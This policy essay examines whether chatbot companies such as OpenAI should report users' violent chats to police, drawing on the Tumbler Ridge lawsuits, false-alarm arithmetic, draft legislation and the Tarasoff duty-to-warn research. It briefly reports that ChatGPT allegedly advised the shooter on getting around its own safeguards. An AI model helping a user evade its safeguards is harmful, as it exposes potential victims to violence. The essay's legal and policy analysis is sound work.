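Edelson PC filed seven suits against OpenAI and Sam Altman for Tumbler Ridge families in federal court in San Francisco on 29 April 2026. Thirty more plaintiffs joined in early September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

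The province filed its own suit that month. Weichel quotes its claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". To win damages for OpenAI's failure to call, the province and the families have to show that this claim is probably true and that OpenAI owed them a duty to call.

Duty is the harder point because American negligence law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. There are exceptions for some relationships, such as a therapist's with a dangerous patient, but OpenAI denies that it has a therapist's duty to warn. It filed its motion to dismiss several weeks before a less redacted version became public on 7 December, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. In September, OpenAI had separately asked for British Columbia's courts to hear dozens of the claims instead.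 No court appears to have ruled on either request yet.

OpenAI also defends the chatbot's conduct, saying ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures may also hurt the company, because the families' lawyers can ask why so many refusals did not lead to a review of the second account. A court would then have to decide whether a refusal by software counts as knowledge by the company.

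Of the claims in these suits, the negligence claim over the failure to call the police bears most directly on referrals. The families also sue for aiding and abetting, product liability and breaches of California's unfair competition law. The first two of these mainly concern what ChatGPT did for the shooter. *Mother Jones* reported, for example, that the chatbot had advised her on getting around its safeguards. A company that lost on product liability would have a reason to change its chatbot, but not necessarily to call the police more often.

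Other plaintiffs make similar arguments. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that by early September OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over harm to consumers, most of them about Tumbler Ridge. The woman suing over her stalker's restored account claims negligence, a design defect and failure to warn, among other things. She alleges that OpenAI's software had flagged the account for "mass casualty weapons". A ruling for her could extend liability further than the Tumbler Ridge cases would, because a company might then be liable for misjudging a flag as well as for deciding not to call the police.

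If the courts accept that OpenAI had no duty to warn, the legal risk of staying silent in the United States will fall again, though the bad publicity will remain. If they find a duty but don't define when it begins, companies will face unclear law whether they disclose chats or stay silent.

### When vagueness leads to too many referrals

An unclear exception makes both a needless referral and a failure to refer easier to defend. A company will prefer to risk whichever mistake would hurt it less. In the United States, a wrongful referral does the company little harm, while staying silent now exposes it to a lawsuit after any attack, so vagueness probably favours reporting. Phone companies had already erred toward disclosure when they answered the FBI's "exigent letters".

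Banks face comparable incentives, since American law can penalise them for failing to report a suspicious transaction and protects them from lawsuits when they do report. They file millions of these reports a year. AI companies make far fewer referrals, and OpenAI's total of about 200 in a quarter seems small given how many people use ChatGPT. Without earlier figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the lawsuits have made OpenAI refer more readily.

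Unnecessary referrals also harm people other than the users they wrongly identify. Laidlaw says police do not have the capacity to receive every suspicion, and a department with hundreds of doubtful chats to read may reach the serious one late. The bomb threat that Anthropic reported in July still needed an officer's attention, although Anthropic's own analyst did not find it credible.

Lawsuits over silence could also lead companies to review fewer chats, because a company that reviewed fewer could more often argue that it could not have known what a user planned. In the story that Q107 republished, Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina said social media companies had cut their safety teams on the logic that "if you don't know, then you can't be held responsible". OpenAI is making a related argument in Florida, where a woman is suing it over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University.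 According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the attacker planned.

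## What clearer rules would say, and what they would cost

A law can influence a company's decision about whether to report a user in several ways. It can define the emergency exception more precisely, so that a sensible report carries little legal risk. It can make companies publish the tests they apply, which may expose a bad test before somebody dies. It can give the decision to outside experts, or it can fine companies that stay silent. All four designs face the problem of false alarms, because hardly anyone who writes about violence is planning to commit it.

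### How many false alarms to expect

Companies do not publish how often their software is wrong, and nobody knows how many of their users are dangerous, so any estimate is partly guesswork. The number of users is the firmest figure. *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a New York Times story in The Star, reported that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users early that year, and the number has probably grown since.

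Suppose that in a given week one user in ten million, or 80 people, writes about a serious attack that they really intend to carry out. Suppose also that the software flags 90% of those people and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everybody else. The share of flagged users who are dangerous is then

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of all users who are dangerous, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With these numbers it comes to 0.09%, or about one flagged user in 1,100.

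Trained employees then read the flagged chats. Suppose that under a strict test they recognise 80% of the dangerous users and mistakenly refer 1% of the harmless ones, and that under a loose test, which tells them to refer anyone they suspect, the figures are 95% and 5%.

| Stage, per week | Dangerous users | Harmless users |
|---|---|---|
| Use ChatGPT | 80 | About 800 million |
| Software flags them | 72 | About 80,000 |
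| Reviewers refer them, strict test | 58 | About 800 |
| Reviewers refer them, loose test | 68 | About 4,000 |

Under the loose test, companies report about 11 more dangerous people to the police each week than under the strict one. They also report about 3,200 more harmless people, or nearly 300 for each additional dangerous person.

OpenAI made about 200 referrals in a quarter, or about 15 a week, far fewer than even the strict row. Either dangerous users are much rarer than one in ten million, or OpenAI applies a stricter test than the one assumed here, or it misses most of them. If the figure of 80 were right, it would miss at least four in five. But if dangerous users were ten times rarer, the right-hand column would barely change, and a company using the strict test would refer more than a hundred harmless people for each dangerous one.

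The false-alarm rate is a guess too. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, told the Times that a threat is in some ways easier to judge in a chat than in a search query because a chat contains much more text. Marple also listed people who cause false alarms, including novelists, fantasists and researchers who write convincing threats to see how a chatbot reacts.

### A permission with definitions

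The first design leaves the choice with the company but replaces words like "emergency" with conditions that a reviewer can check. Most of the parts already exist somewhere. Australia uses a test of reasonable belief, Quebec lists who may receive the warning and requires a record, and the American rule for schools asks staff to state the threat they see. A clause that combined them might read:

1. A provider may disclose a user's messages and account records if it reasonably believes, on facts it can state, that there is a serious risk of death or serious physical injury to any person, including the user, and that the disclosure could help to prevent it. Whether a risk is serious depends on how likely, how grave and how near the harm is. The harm need not be imminent.
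2. The provider may inform the police or an emergency, health or crisis service, including those of an approved foreign country, and anyone whom the user threatens. If the user is the person at risk, it may also inform a contact whom the user has named.
3. The provider may disclose only what the recipient needs to understand the danger and find the people involved. If it sends messages to the police, it must include enough of the conversation, with the chatbot's replies, to show their context.
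4. A trained employee must read the conversation before the provider discloses any of it.
5. The provider must inform the user in writing within 30 days. A court may extend this period if notice would endanger someone or harm an investigation.
6. Whenever an employee considers a disclosure, the provider must record its reasons for making it or not making it. It must publish the totals each year.
7. A provider is not liable to the user for a disclosure that meets paragraphs 1 to 4.

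The approved list in paragraph 2 would let an American company call the Canadian police, but not report a dissident to a government that jails dissidents. Paragraph 1 would require more than the honest belief required by the text of the SCA, though the Fifth Circuit already expects that belief to be reasonable.

In case A, the reviewer can state a victim, a date and a weapon, which is more than enough. The company may tell the police. It may also phone the target, which the SCA's emergency exception does not allow. The user will learn of the disclosure within 30 days, and the police will normally have acted by then.

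The answer in case B depends on what the reviewer can write down. If the reviewer can write only "described shootings for several days", the company may not disclose, because that describes a topic and gives no reason to expect an attack. A gun in the house would change the answer, and so might a grudge against a school or a question about when its corridors are full. Case B is still hard under the clause, but reviewers who disagree are arguing about the same list of facts, and a judge can read the list afterwards.

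In case C, the clause covers the user's own life, so the company may call a crisis team. It may call the sister only if the user has named her as an emergency contact, because a relative is sometimes part of the reason for the despair. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior 2026) suggests that even adult chatbot users may need to designate such a contact. The clause also permits disclosure when a suicidal adult has refused help. A legislature that gave more weight to the refusal would have to say so, because a reviewer should not have to settle that question during an emergency.

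A clear permission may still change very little, because a company with no reason to make referrals is unlikely to start when the statute becomes clearer. Paragraph 6 best addresses this problem by requiring a company to record why it made no referral, which creates evidence that a victim's family can later use. The clause also does not block lawsuits over a failure to make a referral, because paragraph 7 protects a company only against claims by the user.

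A legislature could go further and protect a company that documents a reasonable decision not to report. That would reduce reports made only to avoid liability, but some families would lose their claims. California instead lets therapists limit their liability by making reasonable efforts to warn the victim and notifying the police, according to *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute*. This gives a therapist in doubt a legal reason to warn, and the same protection would give an AI company a legal reason to do so in tens of thousands of doubtful chats.

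### Publishing the test

The second design has the fewest drawbacks, and it involves no sharing of chats. Michael Geist told BetaKit that the public should not need a minister to meet company executives to learn what their safety policies are, and that legislation might be necessary if companies would not explain themselves. A useful explanation would include more than a phrase such as "imminent and credible risk". It would give invented examples of chats that employees would and would not refer, and report how many chats they read, how many they referred and how long they took. Canada's Bill C-34 would require some of this.

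A person planning an attack could read the published test and avoid writing anything that meets it. But a company can publish what its reviewers look for in a plan without revealing what makes its software flag a chat, and OpenAI already publishes its general test. Someone careful enough to study a referral policy would probably not describe the plan in a chat at all.

In an Epoch Times article on the AI provisions of Bill C-34, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil liberties group, argues that companies will take a demand for their referral criteria as encouragement to refer, and will send the police false positives to be safe. The bill would punish a company for leaving its criteria out of the plan but not for making too few referrals, so the legal pressure to refer is weaker than Neilson suggests. Public pressure may be stronger, because a company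 with many referrals looks vigilant if the referral count is the only number published. Companies could also publish the number of mistaken referrals, but only if the police told them how each case ended.

### How the child-abuse reporting law works

Proposals for the other two designs often start from section 2258A of title 18, the American law on reporting child sexual abuse material. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), a provider that gains "actual knowledge" of an apparent violation of the listed laws must report it "as soon as reasonably possible" through the CyberTipline run by NCMEC, the clearing house for such reports.

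Under the statute, the report may include the user's identity, location, images and the complete communication "at the sole discretion of the provider". Van Dort describes the complete communication as required, which the statute's text does not support. NCMEC reviews the report and must make it available to at least one federal, state, local or, in some cases, foreign law enforcement agency. Since December 2025, NCMEC has also had to pass on any supplemental data in the report, according to the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*.

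The U.S. Congress's *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) requires providers to preserve what they report for a year, up from 90 days. It also raised the fines for knowingly and wilfully failing to report. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users can now be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure and $1 million for each later one. For smaller providers, the limits are $600,000 and $850,000. A companion section bars most lawsuits and criminal charges over reporting, with exceptions for misconduct such as recklessness.

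The child-abuse law requires providers to report apparent violations but only permits them to report facts showing that a violation "may be planned or imminent". This is the biggest weakness in the analogy with threats, because a law that required reports of planned shootings would create a duty that the child-abuse law does not.

With few exceptions, an illegal image is also illegal whoever holds it and whatever their intent. The words "I'm going to kill him" may be a crime, a joke, a line of dialogue or an expression of annoyance, and a reader needs the context to tell which.

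The difference narrowed a little when the 2024 Act added child sex trafficking and the enticement of children to the crimes that providers must report, because people commit enticement largely in words. Companies now have to interpret some conversations or risk a fine, and Congress invited NCMEC to issue guidelines on the signs to look for. A law on threats could copy that arrangement, but while enticement is a crime, it is not settled whether a threat made only to a chatbot is one.

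### Experts between the company and the police

Van Dort proposes that companies report to a tipline content "flagged by their algorithms" as a serious threat. The tipline would consult an expert organisation, which would decide whether to tell the police. This would spare companies a decision they are poorly placed to make, and experts who saw cases from every company could notice when a user banned by one moved to another. Unlike NCMEC, which has to make every report available to law enforcement, the experts would hold back most of the reports they received.

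The problem is the number of chats to read. On the assumptions above, the software flags about 80,000 ChatGPT users a week. Reading their chats at ten minutes per user would take more than 13,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for over 330 people on one company's product. An outside body would also hold these chats, nearly all of them from harmless people.

If a company employee had to read each chat first, the number would fall to a manageable level, perhaps a few thousand a week. The company would still make the first decision, but it could apply a lower threshold than it uses for the police, because wrongly referring a chat to a panel of experts does much less damage than wrongly referring it to the police. This would suit case B, and it would have given the OpenAI employees who disagreed about the Tumbler Ridge account somewhere else to send it.

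It is less clear that the experts would judge better. Lior points out that even trained psychotherapists struggle to show that they can predict violence, and the panel would have only the text of the chats. The panel would also be slow. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that the man accused of the Florida State University shooting asked ChatGPT questions in the hours and minutes before the attack, including one about when the campus was busiest. A company would need to keep its power to call the police directly in such cases, so the panel would mostly review cases that could wait.

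Congress would also have to amend the SCA, because a private panel is not a "governmental entity" and the Act's exception for child-abuse reports covers only NCMEC. The panel could then take over dealings with foreign police, as NCMEC does when it forwards reports abroad.

### A duty to report

The best argument for a duty to disclose is that the company has a conflict of interest. Marple said that OpenAI was reluctant to volunteer chats that might make its product look bad, such as chats in which it offered useful scenarios to someone discussing a mass shooting. A fine for withholding such chats would give the company a reason to hand them over. Marple wants chatbot companies to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do, and to let the police decide which threats are credible.

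Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told the Times that this could turn companies into government agents and make their searches unconstitutional. Courts have rejected that argument for the child-abuse law, which does not require companies to search, so a duty drafted the same way would probably survive. Mike German, a former FBI agent, said a flood of reports would overwhelm the police. The loose row of the table gives some idea of how many reports there could be. Canada considered a reporting requirement in 2021 but dropped it after what Emily Laidlaw, in the story CKOM carried, called significant pushback.

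Supporters can answer by narrowing the duty. In an article that Fortune republished in May, Lior (2026) proposes a duty that applies only when software has flagged a user and a human has reviewed the chat, beginning with the most serious and credible threats. This would limit how often the duty applies, but a company could then avoid it by reviewing fewer chats. Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness as an excuse. In a lawsuit that Lior describes, Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that Google's software flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks before his son's suicide, and that Google never restricted it. If nobody at Google read those chats, Lior's duty would not apply unless a court found that Google had been wilfully blind.

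Narrowing the duty also removes much of its purpose. By OpenAI's assessment, a duty limited to credible and imminent threats would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge account. Van Dort concedes that a mandatory law "may not entirely resolve tough cases" like that one.

American legislators have mostly not pursued a duty to report emergencies to law enforcement. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and three federal proposals by late August. Its table, which mostly covers bills that have passed at least one chamber, has a code for emergency reporting to law enforcement, but no bill in the table carries it. Bills that stalled earlier may contain such a duty, but no bill with one appears to be moving through Congress.

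Several bills come close to regulating emergency disclosure but stop short of it. A California Assembly analysis describes a bill that would freeze a chat after a credible expression of crisis until a human moderator decided what to do. The moderator would follow the company's own policy, so the bill would guarantee that someone read the chat but not that anyone called for help. The tracker lists AB 1988, a California bill with this kind of pause, as inactive.

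In Congress, the GUARD Act would punish companies whose chatbots encourage minors to harm themselves or commit violence, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The AI Incident Reporting Act, as PYMNTS describes it, would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous behaviour by their AI systems, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Neither bill seems to address threats that users make.

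Florida may go further. In September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called for criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots contribute to crimes, and said that the Florida State questions should at least have triggered an alert to the police. WLRN reported at the time that nobody had drafted the bill.

### What happened when therapists had to warn

American states have imposed a similar duty on therapists for decades. The duty grew out of the case of Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley who told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he wanted to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. Clinicians there notified the campus police, who detained him, found him rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and he killed her.

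In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. In a later case it required an identifiable victim, and the user in case B does not identify one. Lior counts 29 states that now impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that permit a warning and four that do neither. The clinicians in *Tarasoff* did call the police, so a rule like the SCA's exception, which lets a company tell only government bodies, would not have got a warning to Tarasoff herself.

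The main evidence suggests that such duties lead to more deaths. Edwards (2014), *Doing Their Duty*, used the fact that states adopted different laws at different times. Its fixed-effects model compares homicide rates in the same state with and without a law, which controls for permanent differences between states. Edwards found that mandatory duties raised the homicide rate by 5%, or 0.4, presumably per 100,000 people. An earlier version, Edwards (2011), *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, covers 1981 to 2003, and a mandatory duty was in force in 46% of its combinations of state and year.

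Edwards's explanation is that patients who know about the duty stop talking about violence or avoid treatment, and that therapists may turn risky patients away. In surveys Edwards cites, 25% to 60% of therapists thought patients had become more reluctant to talk. Edwards warns that therapists have a motive to exaggerate this, since the duty exposes them to lawsuits.

The result survived Edwards's other tests, but it is still uncertain. About half the states had adopted some version of the rule by 1986, during a decade when crime was rising for reasons that researchers still dispute. If the early adopters were the states where crime was about to rise fastest, the model's estimate could include increases in crime that the law did not cause.

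The size of the effect is also surprising. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of British homicides. If the American share were similar and the whole 5% increase came from this group, their killings would have had to rise by half. This makes 5% look high, but it does not refute the study, because the increase might also come from people who avoid treatment altogether, who are not counted in the 10%.

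A duty to warn might do less harm when it drives people away from a chatbot than from a therapist, because therapy may prevent violence and it is uncertain whether talking to ChatGPT does. But the duty might be harder to apply to chatbots. A therapist knows a few dozen patients well and will seldom have to warn anyone, while a chatbot company would apply its duty to hundreds of millions of people it has never met.

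### What users would lose

Any rule that depends on what users write gives companies a reason to read more of it. Geist told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference between that and monitoring a chatbot. The comparison is fair, but OpenAI and Anthropic already scan chats, so for their users such a rule would increase monitoring they are already subject to. A duty to report would matter more for a small company that does not scan chats, if it came to fear that a court would treat its failure to scan as wilful blindness.

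Reducing false alarms takes more surveillance. Zadig said that judging a threat properly means finding out where the user lives, what they have posted on other platforms and whether they have the means to carry it out. Anthropic did something like this when it ran a background check on the Oklahoma man who threatened its office. A careful company therefore investigates harmless users, most of whom will never know, to spare them a police visit.

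People who expect a report may also stop asking for help. Edwards (2013), in *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide*, found about 9% more teenage suicides in states with duty-to-warn laws and no such effect among adults. Like the homicide study, this one is weakened by other differences between the states. But the result is what one would expect if teenagers fear that an adult will hear what they say, and it counts against extending a duty to case C. The fear may be nearly as strong under a voluntary rule, because a user who reads that the company "may" contact the police cannot know when it will.

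Van Dort acknowledges that police visits can startle people and escalate. Under the strict row of the table, companies would refer about 40,000 harmless people to the police each year. If every referral led to a visit and one visit in 10,000 ended in a death or serious injury, there would be about four such cases a year. That would be tolerable if the referrals prevented a school shooting, but hard to defend if they prevented nothing. Under the loose row, there would be about twenty cases a year.

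Companies can also make an attack harder without telling anyone about the user. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and, when a user's recent chats contain warning signs, will be more guarded with information that could be misused. A novelist flagged by mistake would then get a less helpful answer. These limits don't help the target in case A, because the attacker already has the weapon and the date.
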